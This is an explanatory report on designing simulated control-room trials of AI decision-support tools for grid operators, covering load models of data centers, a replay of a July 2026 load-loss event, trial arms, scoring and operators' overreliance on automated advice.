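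## Building the scenarios in a simulated control room

PNNL plans to run its tests in a simulated control room because researchers can't disconnect 3,800 MW of real data center load to check an AI tool's advice. In the simulation, they can rerun an event with one detail changed. The results will depend on how closely the simulated grid and data centers behave like real ones, and engineers know much less about how data centers behave than about how the grid does.

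### How a control-room simulator works

The core of a simulator is a network model of the lines, transformers, generators and loads. At each time step, software solves the power-flow equations and updates the frequency from the gap between supply and demand. It then samples this exact state every few seconds, adds noise, and delays or drops some values to produce the imperfect readings a control room would receive. If a simulated line carries 186.7 MW, the operator might see 185 MW a few seconds late.

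The readings go to an energy management system (EMS), the software that real control rooms use to show alarms and diagrams and to send commands. When an operator opens a breaker on the screen, the command goes back to the network model, which calculates the effects in the next step. An instructor triggers events such as a line failure and plays the people outside the room, such as a data center's shift engineer who doesn't yet know why the site disconnected from the grid.

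*Operator training simulator*, the final report of a project by Empros Systems International and three partners, describes how to build such a simulator by extending an existing energy management system. Operators then work with familiar screens, so researchers running a trial are less likely to mistake trouble with new software for trouble caused by the AI tool.

The AI tool should receive only the readings that reach the EMS. If a developer connects it directly to the network model, the tool will get exact values with no delay, and its results will look better than they should.

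A power-flow checker can gain the same unfair advantage. If it uses the simulator's own network model, its predictions will always match the simulation, whereas a real utility's model contains errors. Suppose the reactance of line 1–3 in the three-bus network is 10 percent lower than the utility's records show. The checker would calculate that moving 60 MW to bus 2 puts 180 MW on that line, exactly at the limit, and would approve the move. The line would actually carry about 186 MW. Researchers should therefore give the checker a slightly inaccurate copy of the network model.

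### What PNNL's two control rooms can reproduce

PNNL's *Grid Control Room Operations Research* describes PRIME, a testbed that connects GE's e-terra energy management system (EMS) to PowerWorld, a commercial grid simulator. Operators respond to a simulated event on the EMS screens and see the effects of their actions in real time. PNNL gives the example of a forced oscillation, which is sustained by an outside source such as a cycling load.

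According to PNNL, PowerWorld simulates periods of several minutes to several days and can handle networks of up to 250,000 buses. That time range suits redispatch, voltage correction and the return of load, but not a fault that lasts less than 50 milliseconds or an oscillation that repeats every few seconds. PRIME presumably uses a faster type of simulation for its oscillations, but PNNL doesn't give the time step.

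The center has other software for faster events. PSS/E and PSLF can simulate the seconds after a fault. PSCAD can simulate the voltage and current waveforms, a method called electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation. At a typical step of 50 microseconds, half an hour of EMT simulation takes 36 million steps, so engineers tend to use it for one site or a small area and give the control-room simulator a simpler version of the result. PNNL doesn't say whether any of these programs feeds the operators' displays.

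The scenarios can also include physical equipment. PNNL lists a connection to PowerNET, a testbed for hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real devices respond to a simulated grid. A real UPS would be especially useful because it would run its own transfer logic, so nobody would have to guess the settings.

The center's live feeds include readings from utilities' PMUs. PNNL also compiled the National PMU Dataset, which covers two years in each of the three US grid interconnections. The dataset could supply realistic background for a simulation, but PNNL doesn't say whether any of the recordings were made near large data centers.

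### A set of scenarios

PNNL has not published its scenarios. The set below would cover the main data center problems and most of the emergencies in the July announcement.

| Scenario | What operators see | What they don't know | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden load loss | Voltage dips, then a large surplus of power | Which sites will leave next, and when load will return | Treating the surplus as permanent |
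| Slow oscillation | Power swinging every 2.5 seconds | Whether a data center or a weakness in the grid is the cause | Fixing the wrong problem |
| Storm with a load loss | Lines failing while data centers switch to backup power | Which line will fail next | Planning for a network that no longer exists |
| False sensor data | Readings that look normal | The true flows | Trusting readings because they agree |
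| Quiet period | Ordinary changes in load | That nothing is wrong | Giving advice nobody needs |

The oscillation scenario needs two versions that look alike at first. In one, a data center's computing load rises and falls every 2.5 seconds. In the other, the grid has a poorly damped natural oscillation at the same frequency. Dominion's engineers initially mistook the first situation for the second. If the tool recommends calling the data center in both versions, it has matched a familiar pattern without finding the cause. Switching a line can help distinguish the two, because it usually shifts the frequency of a natural oscillation but not the rhythm of a computing job.

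For the storm, suppose the data center in the three-bus network has switched to backup power when the wind disables line 2–3. All of the site's power would have to come over line 1–3, which can carry only 180 MW. A tool that plans for the full 300 MW to return would overload the line by 120 MW. PNNL could choose realistic failures with EGRASS, its software for simulating disaster damage. For a wildfire, the researchers could let operators decide which lines to turn off.

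False data is easy to detect if only one reading is wrong. If the data center's meter shows 240 MW while the two lines supplying it show 200 and 100 MW, the numbers don't add up. A careful attacker would also change the line readings to 160 and 80 MW and lower the generator's reading to 240 MW. The readings would then satisfy the power-flow equations and pass a physics check, and line 1–3 would appear to be safely below its limit although it is carrying 200 MW. The tool could find the problem only from a separate source, such as a PMU on another communications network or a call to the site.

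PNNL has run simulator sessions with compromised data before. Spokane Journal of Business' *Tri-Cities lab believes its pilot-like mock scenarios could help avoid blackouts* reports that operators worked a second shift in the simulator after cybersecurity training. Once they knew that information might be false, they found problems faster and were better at coming up with new courses of action, though their responses varied widely. Some of the improvement may have come from practice during the first shift. But the study suggests that a warning can change how operators behave, so every crew in a trial should get the same briefing.

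Quiet periods should contain events that look like the start of an emergency. A line could trip and reconnect without any data center disconnecting from the grid, or a site's load could fall by 300 MW because a computing job finished. The right advice in both cases may be to do nothing. A tool that gave one unnecessary warning an hour would produce almost 8,800 a year, while Northern Virginia has two or three publicly known large load losses a year.

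### Replaying 22 July 2026

PJM and Dominion have published enough data to recreate roughly what operators saw that morning. Wharton's charts cover 7:45 to 8:15 and show load, ACE, frequency, power exports, and the voltage at 22 substations. The replay could start with 99,984 MW of load in PJM, 17,448 MW of it in Dominion's territory, and an ACE of −246 MW.

It would also need a network model, the generators' schedules, and the location and size of each capacitor bank and reactor. The published slides don't include these, and utilities usually keep such details confidential for security reasons. PNNL would have to get them from PJM and Dominion or simulate a similar event on an artificial network.

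| Time | What operators and the tool see | What stays hidden | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 7:56:09 | Normal readings | A fitting is overheating | None |
| 7:56:09 to 7:56:32 | A line trips and fails to reconnect, with voltage alarms from 7:56:15 | The line is broken, so each retry will cause another dip | Watch, or block further retries |
| 7:56:33 to 7:57:39 | Load falls by 2,970 MW, and voltage, frequency and ACE rise | Which sites are on backup power, and what would make others leave | Disconnect capacitor banks, connect reactors, block retries, lower generation |
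| 7:57:40 to 8:06 | Load falls by another 1,099 MW | When each site can return | Keep correcting voltage, lower generation, call the data centers |
| 8:06 to about 8:26 | ACE is back within its limit and load returns | The order in which sites will return | Pace the return, raise generation, reconnect capacitors as voltage falls |

Blocking retries is acceptable only if the utility's equipment and procedures allow it. Experienced operators should agree on the full list of acceptable actions before anyone sees the tool's advice. They should also list harmful actions, such as connecting more capacitors while voltage is high or shutting down so many generators that the grid is short of power when the load returns.

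The replay can't be based on the order of events in Dominion's log, because the log's time for the second loss of load conflicts with PJM's readings. The cause of that loss is also uncertain. PJM attributes it to high voltage, and the American Public Power Association gives a similar account. But Dominion's slides say that load left during the attempts to reconnect the line, and describe high voltage only as a result of the loss. Dominion's log shows the last attempts at 7:57:25 and 7:57:30, just before the time it gives for the second loss. Those attempts could have caused two more voltage dips, which may have contributed to the loss.

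Three versions of the replay would cover these possibilities. If high voltage causes the second loss, disconnecting capacitors quickly can prevent it. If the extra dips cause it, blocking the last two retries can prevent it. If the second loss follows the first within seconds, operators can't prevent it. Disconnecting capacitors is reasonable in every version because voltage is too high, but a tool should not present this as certain to stop more sites from leaving.

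The log lists three capacitor banks at 7:56:10 but doesn't show whether they opened or closed, which is another gap that affects voltage. The researchers would have to ask Dominion or simulate both cases.

Before using the replay, they should run it with the actions that operators and automatic equipment actually took and check that it roughly reproduces the peaks in ACE and frequency that PJM recorded. They can also check it against the figures Dominion published for how generators helped to lower the voltage (−266 megavars for generation close to the event and −150 for generation farther away).

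The instructor can script the first loss by removing 2,970 MW at a fixed time, since no operator could have stopped it. Scripting the second loss would be a mistake, because the load would disconnect even if the operators had already corrected the voltage, and good advice would appear to make no difference. The simulator instead needs a load model that makes the data centers respond to the voltage.

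### How load models represent a data center

A simple load model treats a data center as one or more blocks that leave and return according to fixed rules. A block leaves when voltage stays below a threshold V_d for a time T_d. It can return once voltage has stayed above another threshold, V_r, for a time T_r. Its demand then rises steadily to the original level:

P(t) = min[P₀, R × (t − t_r)]

P₀ is the demand before the disturbance, R is the rate of increase in MW per second, and t_r is the time when the block reconnects. Each setting can change the outcome. For example, if V_d is 70 percent of normal and T_d is 20 milliseconds, a block disconnects when voltage dips to 65 percent for 40 milliseconds but stays connected if voltage dips only to 75 percent.

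Grid planners have long used a composite load model, which combines motors, electronics and other equipment. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, its electronic part has no time delays. NERC now tells planners to use, at minimum, a newer model called PERC1 or an equivalent. PERC1 includes delays and a gradual return, but typical settings bring the load back far too soon to reproduce the July event. They reconnect a site after about 4 to 10 seconds and restore its full demand over another 10 to 15. The simulated surplus would end in less than half a minute, while the real one lasted up to 30 minutes, so operators would face a different problem.

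### The evidence behind the models

For their November 2026 review, Cheerla and Yogarathnam looked for evidence that data center load models predict what real facilities do. They screened 1,424 records from research databases, kept 95, and added 65 other documents such as grid rules and operators' reports. They graded each of the 160 documents by its strongest evidence. Grid-side measurements ranked highest, followed by measurements inside a facility, laboratory tests, data from manufacturers or questionnaires, and simulation alone. Computing records, such as how busy the processors were, had a separate category.

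These grades describe where the evidence came from, not how good the study was, so the reviewers also asked eight questions about each important claim. For example, they asked whether the engineers had fixed the model's settings before the comparison, kept the test event out of tuning, and decided in advance how much error was acceptable. If engineers adjust a model until it matches an event, the reviewers call even a close match calibration, and they require a different event for validation.

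They found no successful validation of a facility-specific model on a held-out event. They also compared eight types of model with eight kinds of behavior, such as riding through a dip or recovering afterward. They found evidence for 33 of the 64 combinations, but for 25 of those, it included no electrical measurements of what the model represented.

The review is limited because one person did all the grading and because utilities may have validated models privately, although private validation doesn't help a trial team that can't see it.

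Machine learning has not yet solved the problem. The reviewers examined another 70 studies of models that learn from data. Eight tested a model on held-out grid events, all of them simulated. None of the 70 studies used grid-side measurements from a data center.

Only two studies compared a standard model with a measured data center event, and both found a mismatch. One involved the 200 MW site in the western United States that stayed connected while its current doubled. In the other, Sleiman, Sahami and colleagues (2025) used recordings of two voltage dips at data centers. With default settings, the composite model's current was off by 112 percent for a 0.22-second dip to 55 percent of normal voltage, and by 22 percent for a shallower dip.

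The researchers then used machine learning to find better settings, drawing on 2,806 sampled combinations. Errors fell to 9 percent for the deep dip and 6.6 percent for the shallow one. But the researchers fitted each dip separately, also adjusting the length and strength of the simulated fault, and didn't test the settings from one dip on the other. *Data Center Load Reductions* (2026) notes that several combinations of settings can reproduce the same record, so settings that fit one event well may still give wrong results for the next.

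### Why a model that fits can still fail

Cheerla and Yogarathnam built an artificial example that shows how this happens. In it, one block of a facility carries 40 percent of the load and disconnects when voltage falls below 70 percent of normal. Another carries 35 percent and disconnects below 60 percent. The rest of the load stays connected. If a block disconnects twice within 30 seconds, it stays on battery power for a minute.

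They fitted a model without that memory to two single dips, to 65 and 55 percent, and it matched both to within about 1 percent. They then tried three new events:

| New event | What the facility did | What the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One dip to 50 percent | About 75 percent of the load left | Nearly the same |
| One dip to 58 percent | About 75 percent left | 40 percent left |
| Two dips to 55 percent, 1.5 seconds apart | The load stayed on battery | The load returned |

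The model failed at 58 percent because the two original dips didn't show where between 55 and 65 percent the second block would disconnect, and the fitting software chose a threshold of about 55 percent instead of 60. It failed on the two-dip event because no choice of settings could make it account for an earlier dip.

Real data centers that count dips have this kind of memory. PERC1 can't count dips, and a model without that memory would treat the fourth dip in a replay of July exactly like the first. PERC1's developers are working on a successor for the new ride-through rules.

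Owners also change their facilities' settings, so a model based on an older event may no longer match how a facility behaves. Even on the same day, some UPS equipment can switch between constantly converting the grid's power and passing it straight to the servers to save energy. These modes respond differently to a voltage dip, so the model has to reflect the one in use.

Sites affect one another through the grid's voltage. Suppose voltage starts at 103 percent of normal, each 1,000 MW of lost load raises it by 2 percentage points, and some sites disconnect when it exceeds 108 percent. If one 100 MW site disconnects, voltage rises by only 0.2 points and no other sites follow. If 2,970 MW disconnects, voltage reaches about 109 percent and more sites follow. A study of one site at a time would miss this effect. The reviewers found no model that had reproduced the cascade in July.

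Engineers often test a load model by feeding it the voltage recorded during an event. The model's response can't change that voltage, so the test doesn't show how the load and the grid affect each other. One study in the review found that a model could match the measured power in such a test but behave differently when connected to a simulated network, as it must be in a control-room scenario.

According to Dominion's slides, one data center also fed the fault from its own side in July, apparently three times. That behavior is hard to represent as ordinary load.

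### What a test with unproven models can support

A simulated trial can still be useful despite these failures. Cheerla and Yogarathnam distinguish predictions from sensitivity studies, which show what would happen under stated assumptions. A trial could support the claim that crews using the tool can prevent a second loss if sites leave the grid when voltage exceeds 108 percent, but not that the tool would have prevented the real second loss in July.

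The researchers should vary the load's behavior. Combining three voltage thresholds, three dip-counting rules and three return times would give 27 versions of the replay. Software could run the tool through all of them without operators, and crews could then work through the few in which its advice made the most difference or did the most harm. If the tool does well only under one set of assumptions, the researchers should report that.

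### Public load data and models

PNNL's *Reliable Integration of AI Data Centers at Scale* (Nandanoori, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes power use in two public datasets, MIT Supercloud and SURF. It also introduces a "rudimentary model" for generating synthetic load profiles, which are artificial records of demand over time.

*Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads*, by another PNNL team (Kwon, Mukherjee and Adetola, 2025), uses three sets of load profiles. The first has sharp spikes from short AI jobs. In the second, demand jumps to a high level and stays there, as it might at the start of training; this set also includes a site whose load keeps swinging by nearly 20 percent. These two sets draw on the MIT data. The third is synthetic and rises in steps as jobs arrive.

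To generate the synthetic set, the program starts a new job at each step with a probability equal to the arrival rate times the length of the step. With 0.5 jobs per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, the probability is 5 percent. The job goes to a random idle server, which uses full power until the job finishes, and cooling demand gradually follows.

The published procedure appears to simulate one rack of servers and multiply the result by the number of racks, so the load from every rack would rise and fall together. If 100 racks varied independently, the random swings in their total load would be only about a tenth as large relative to that total. The profiles therefore suit a deliberately hard scenario better than an ordinary day.

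Kwon and colleagues connected three data centers to a modified version of a standard 68-bus test network with 16 generators. They also developed measures of grid stress that operators could use as real-time warnings. The network is small enough to simulate quickly, but it doesn't represent a real region.

All these profiles describe how demand changes with computing work, but they don't show whether a site would disconnect from the grid during a voltage dip. PNNL's data center model library, which contains EMT models of typical components and whole facilities, is more relevant to that question. PNNL released a beta version of the report on the library in August 2026. It compared its simplified models with more detailed ones and its data center model with PERC1. These checks can catch programming errors, but two models can agree and both be wrong. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition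 Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) confirms that nobody has yet validated the library against measured data. ERCOT has released a similar model of an AI data center, also without validating it against real hardware.

Researchers could model the network with Texas2k, an artificial grid with 2,751 buses and 85.8 gigawatts of demand. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) used it to estimate the cost of reinforcing lines. Texas2k resembles the Texas grid overall but does not copy individual facilities, so a trial team could publish a scenario without revealing where a real grid is vulnerable.

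| Resource | Good for | Not enough for |
|---|---|---|
| MIT and SURF load data | Oscillations, fast changes in demand, quiet periods | Deciding whether a site leaves during a dip |
| PNNL's synthetic profiles | Many variations of job-driven demand | Realistic swings across many racks |
| PNNL and ERCOT's EMT models | Exploring how UPS and protection settings affect a site | Predicting a particular site's response |
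| Texas2k | Redispatch, line failures, scenarios others can repeat | Replaying Northern Virginia |
| PJM and Dominion's July records | Timing and totals for the replay | Each site's settings |

The most useful addition would be recordings from the connection points of real data centers during several disturbances, along with the state of each site's UPS. Cheerla and Yogarathnam recommend at least 120 PMU readings a second, instead of the usual 30 or 60. They say utilities' existing records are enough to begin validating models. PNNL's ties to utilities make it well placed to ask for those records.

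### Keeping events unseen by a language model

Engineers can test a load model on an event they didn't use to tune it. That isn't enough for a language model, because its training data may include reports of the event. PJM published its account of what happened in July in early August 2026, and news reports followed. A model trained on later text might recommend disconnecting capacitors because of those reports, and the same advice could be wrong in a new event.

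Knowing about past events is useful in a control room. The July replay can still show whether the tool reads the displays correctly and gives clear advice, but it can't be the main evidence that the tool can handle new events.

The strongest test would use events that happened after the developers froze the tool, including its language model, rules and document library. The team should also turn off web search, since a model can look up events that were not in its training data. Unpublished utility recordings are the next best choice, but the team should check whether an engineer has used the same events to write a rule or adjust a load model.

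Changing names and times helps only a little, because four dips on a 230-kilovolt line followed by a loss of almost 3,000 MW would still be easy to recognize. It is better to keep the beginning and change what happens next, since a tool that relies on memory would still give the answer from the July event. In one version, the load could return after 40 seconds, so that turning down many generators would cause a shortage. In another, a capacitor bank could fail to disconnect.

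The team can also test directly for memorization by giving the model only the readings from before the first loss and asking what will happen. If the model predicts a loss of 2,970 MW, the event was probably in its training data. A vague or wrong answer is less conclusive, because the model may have memorized the right response to the event but not the number.

The final scenarios also have to stay secret until the trial is over. PNNL is helping to build the tools it will evaluate, so the scenario writers should not also tune the tools. They could keep the files on the center's servers and send AWS's cloud only the readings needed at each moment. Once a crew or a tool has worked through a scenario, the tool's developers can learn from it, so the next version will need a new scenario.

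## Running the trial with operators and scoring it

PNNL has published the results of at least two trials in which people used new software in its simulated control room. Neither trial showed a clear overall benefit, and the reasons are useful for planning a trial of the AWS tools.

### PNNL's trials in 2009 and 2022

Greitzer, Dauenhauer and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC*, compared people working with and without two displays that PNNL had developed. One mapped the line failures that would cause problems elsewhere, and the other showed which sensor readings were unreliable. Seven power system professionals from three utilities in Washington State took part. Two utility experts rated recordings of their work, and the ratings showed no significant difference in overall performance.

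The trial was almost too small to detect a difference between the groups. There are only 35 ways to split seven people into groups of three and four, so even if everyone with the display had outscored everyone without it, a two-sided rank test would have given a p-value of 2/35, or 0.057. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the display made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The two raters also agreed only moderately, and they could presumably see from the screen recordings who had the new display.

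Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested ACAT, a PNNL neural network that recommends how to prevent the overloads or voltage problems that a failure would cause. The one participant in their pilot worked through seven scenarios with and without ACAT, and was slower with it in four. ACAT identified substations by number, although operators know them by name. It also often recommended cutting off customers, a last resort that the participant never needed.

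In one scenario he took almost twice as long with ACAT and trusted it less than the written procedures, but his solution required only about half as much change to the grid. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because he had already solved the scenario once without ACAT. In another scenario he remembered the answer.

### Three arms in random order

If a trial compared the AWS tools only with today's displays, it could not show whether the neuro-symbolic part helped. Operators might do better just because a language model had summarized the alarms. The trial therefore needs at least three arms:

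- existing displays, alarms and procedures
- the same, plus a plain language model
- the same, plus the neuro-symbolic tool, built on that language model

The difference between the last two arms is the effect of the neuro-symbolic part, as long as both use the same data and screen layout. A fourth arm with a conventional solver and no language model would show whether operators need the language model.

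Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a similar design in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups. The first had the basic alarm system, the second also had software that filtered out less important alarms, the third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added AI advice. Without the two middle groups, the researchers could have credited the AI with a gain that came from better alarms.

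A grid trial should use certified operators, since students and online volunteers may use advice differently. Certified operators are hard to recruit because utilities need them on shift. According to *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026), PNNL encourages utilities to take part in its training research by offering credit hours toward NERC certification. Four utilities took part in an earlier round.

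Each crew could work in all three arms, with a different scenario each time so that nobody could solve one from memory. Three arms can come in six orders, and each order can start with any of three scenarios, so 18 crews would cover every combination once. With two operators per crew, the trial would need 36 people. The researchers should assign the combinations to crews at random, or they might unknowingly give the tool to the strongest crews.

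In this design, a crew that receives bad advice in the morning may distrust good advice in the afternoon. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes a trust experiment that avoided this problem by putting each person in only one condition. The researchers calculated that their six-condition design needed 158 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A grid trial is unlikely to get that many operators, but its report could still give the results of each crew's first session separately, because nothing earlier in the trial could have affected them.

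Training needs as much planning as the trial sessions. Greitzer and colleagues thought that unfamiliar tools might explain their weak results, and the 2022 participant said he hadn't used ACAT enough to know how reliable it was. Crews should practice with both AI systems until their times stop improving, and they should see some of each system's mistakes during practice.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to score it |
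|---|---|
| Time to a correct diagnosis | From the first abnormal reading until the crew names the right cause |
| Limit violations | How far each value exceeds its limit, multiplied by how long |
| Harmful advice | How often the tool gives it, and how often the crew follows it |
| Missed events | Events that the tool or crew doesn't identify in time to act |
| False alarms | Unneeded warnings per hour of quiet operation |
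| Workload | NASA Task Load Index and heart-rate variability |
| Situational awareness | Questions during the scenario, and a self-rating afterward |

Some crews will never reach a correct diagnosis. The analysis has to include them, recorded as "not solved within 30 minutes". Otherwise, a tool that made hard scenarios impossible to solve could appear to shorten the average diagnosis time, because only the easy scenarios would count.

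A line that carries 200 MW for six minutes against a limit of 180 MW would score 120 MW-minutes for limit violations. Wenskovitch and colleagues also scored how much the operator changed the grid, since redispatch costs money and switching high-voltage equipment carries some risk. Both scores come from the simulator's records, so nobody's opinion of the tool can affect them. Experts who judge diagnoses or advice should work from transcripts that don't reveal which arm a crew was in.

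The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire about mental demand (M), physical demand (P), time pressure (T), effort (E), frustration (F) and the person's own success (S). *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) describes its use with nuclear reactor operators and gives this unweighted version, with each answer from 0 to 100:

workload = [M + P + T + E + F + (100 − S)] / 6

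An operator who answered 80, 10, 90, 70 and 50 for the five demands and 60 for success would score about 57. But people don't always notice how hard they are working. In the 2022 pilot, the questionnaire showed little difference between working with and without ACAT, while the participant's heartbeat varied less with ACAT in several scenarios, which is a sign of higher mental workload. Results from one participant are only weak evidence, but they are a good reason to use both the questionnaire and heartbeat measurements.

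Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. The standard test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which researchers freeze the simulator, blank the screens and ask operators questions. After a load transfer, they could ask how much load had left the grid, why, and how voltage would change if it all came back at once. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which asks operators to rate their own awareness, is easier to run, but an operator who confidently believes a wrong explanation could score well on it.

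Fallon's slides describe a third approach, which compares the displays an operator opens after an event with the best sequence. For example, the best sequence might be the alarm list, line diagram, voltage display and generation display, while the operator opens the alarm list, generation display, line diagram and weather map. Three of the five displays that appear in either list appear in both, so the content score is 60 percent. Two of the three shared displays are in the right relative order, so the order score is 67 percent. A good AI tool might make some displays unnecessary, so the best sequence may have to differ between arms.

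### Illustration: 300 runs without harmful advice

Suppose the tool runs through 300 independent scenarios and never gives harmful advice. The true rate of harmful advice, p, could still be above zero. If it were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.00994

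If none of the 300 runs produces harmful advice, the trial would support a claim that harmful advice occurs in no more than about 1 percent of such runs. This upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so showing a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. A single harmful recommendation in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation depends on the runs being independent. If the 300 runs were ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the tool always responded to a scenario in the same way, they would amount to only ten tests, and the upper bound would be about 26 percent. Small changes to a scenario help only if they could change the tool's answer.

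At half an hour each, 300 runs would take a crew 150 hours. It makes more sense to test the tool's advice with software and save the operators for testing whether they notice bad advice.

### Illustration: one check a minute

A detector that checks for trouble every minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of them, that is about 526 false alarms a year, or one every 17 hours. Suppose the region has four real events a year and the detector catches all of them:

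4 / (4 + 526) ≈ 0.75 percent

The detector would be right on 99.9 percent of its checks, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could give only four false alarms a year, or about one for every 131,000 checks.

A control-room trial is far too short to confirm such a low rate. Ten quiet hours contain 600 checks, and even if none produced a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.5 percent, or more than 2,600 false alarms a year. To confirm the rate, the researchers would need to run the detector on at least nine months of recorded data without a false alarm. They would actually need more data than that, because one odd reading can last several minutes, so neighboring checks aren't fully independent.

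### How people respond to automated advice

People who rely too much on automation follow wrong advice and miss problems that the software didn't flag. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that studies have found both mistakes in aviation and other monitoring work. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favorable view of AI.

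Certified operators may do better than that. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of overreliance in nine studies and none in four others. Those four all had experts doing tasks that fit their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to check the AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy had about 60 percent lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. This is consistent with the survey's findings, though military training differs from grid training.

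There is less evidence from control rooms, and it tends to be favorable. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied 47 people in a simulated chemical plant and reported that AI support lowered perceived workload and improved situational awareness. They also cite a nuclear study of 32 graduate students in which a support system cut both errors and decision time by 25 percent. Neither result shows how experienced grid operators would behave when the advice is wrong.

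One of the closest examples from a working grid is GridOptions, an AI tool that the Dutch and German grid operator TenneT uses to plan for overloaded lines up to a day ahead. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators scored 90 percent on task completion, with partial credit for tasks where they needed help, and their trust in AI averaged 69 out of 100. The three operators who rated workload all rated it zero.

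These scores suggest that the tool is easy to use, but they are weak evidence of its safety. The test had no comparison group, and the researchers chose two of the three workload raters because those two had done so well on the earlier tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that no test case included poor advice.

A trial of the AWS tools therefore has to include wrong advice deliberately. In the AWS test of Automated Reasoning checks, about 1 in 18 approved answers was wrong. At that rate, an operator who saw 12 recommendations would on average see fewer than one bad one. The researchers could plant three, including one that looks good until the load returns, and then estimate the risk in normal use:

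harmful actions = share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice that operators follow

If 1 in 18 recommendations were wrong and operators followed 40 percent of the wrong ones, about 1 in 45 recommendations would lead to a harmful action. This estimate may be too low, because operators who keep finding planted errors will probably check more carefully than they would after months of good advice.

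The trial must also count how often operators reject good advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues for measuring this together with how often they follow bad advice. A crew that ignored all of the tool's advice would never follow bad advice, but it would also get no benefit from the tool.

False alarms lead people to ignore a tool. A UK air traffic controller quoted in *Trustworthy AI* (2025) recalled that at least half of the conflicts one warning system flagged "were never conflicts". Controllers had to learn to pick out the real ones, and they had a steady supply of alerts to practice on. A grid operator with four real events a year would get little practice.

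Researchers should also run the tool alone, with software carrying out its recommendations in the simulator. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* cites an analysis of 370 experimental results in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were more common in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the person. If operators using the tool did worse than the tool alone, its advice might be good but poorly presented. That result by itself would not justify letting the tool act without an operator, who may still be the only protection against a rare and serious mistake.

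### Whether explanations and proofs help

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did not make the human-AI team more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and its confidence.

However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking an answer is much easier than solving the problem. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance on some neuro-symbolic advice. If the tool recommends moving 60 MW to bus 2 and shows that this leaves 180 MW on a line with a limit of 180 MW, an operator can check the arithmetic in seconds, but would need longer to work out the 60 MW figure without help.

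A proof doesn't help an operator notice what it leaves out, such as the failure of line 2–3, and it may discourage the operator from looking. The display should therefore list the failures the tool tested and the age of its readings. A trial could compare crews who see only the word "Valid" with crews who see the rule, the numbers and the untested conditions. Both groups should receive some valid proofs that rest on a wrong reading. There is little direct evidence to predict the result, since *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* describes this kind of teamwork as underexplored.

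Having people make their own decision before they see the AI's also reduces overreliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. This would suit planning for the return of load, when operators have several minutes, but not moments when voltage is rising and more data centers may disconnect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that research on whether time pressure increases overreliance is inconclusive, so the trial should include both fast and slow scenarios.

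Deciding first may also help operators keep their skills. Amazu and colleagues warn that long periods of monitoring leave operators "out of the loop", and that operators suddenly become critical when the automation fails. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research on office work in which fluent AI help gave people a strong feeling of understanding but taught them the least. A trial of a few days can't detect a slow loss of skill. PNNL would need to test crews without the tool, let them use it in regular simulator sessions for several months, and then test them without it again. A comparison group should spend the same hours in the simulator, because practice alone would improve scores.

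### Helping operators "without overwhelming" them

Hay, the PNNL researcher, said the aim was to support human oversight "without overwhelming the operators with too much information". Operators need this help. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki gives the example of 1,000 alarms an hour. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes operators watching dozens of screens with few indications of what to do.

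The aim isn't new, either. The Department of Energy's *Enabling Situation Assessment/Awareness for Utility Operators and Cybersecurity Professionals* describes a PNNL-led project of almost $2 million, scheduled for 2014 to 2019, that was meant to reduce operators' "cognitive burden" with better displays.

The evidence on whether AI advice does this is mixed. Perceived workload fell in the chemical plant study and was minimal at TenneT, but the 2022 participant said interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem himself. The TenneT operators were planning ahead, with no emergency in progress. ACAT is closer to PNNL's new project in setting and purpose. However, it was an early prototype, and a modern language model could easily have translated its bus numbers into names.

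A tool is more likely to reduce an operator's workload if it replaces something they already read, such as by showing one message in place of 200 alarms, than if it adds a chat window to the existing screens. The trial could count the messages each crew receives and measure the time spent reading and checking them. An operator who accepts everything without checking will also report an easy shift, so PNNL could reasonably claim success if workload fell and crews still caught at least as many planted errors and real problems as before.

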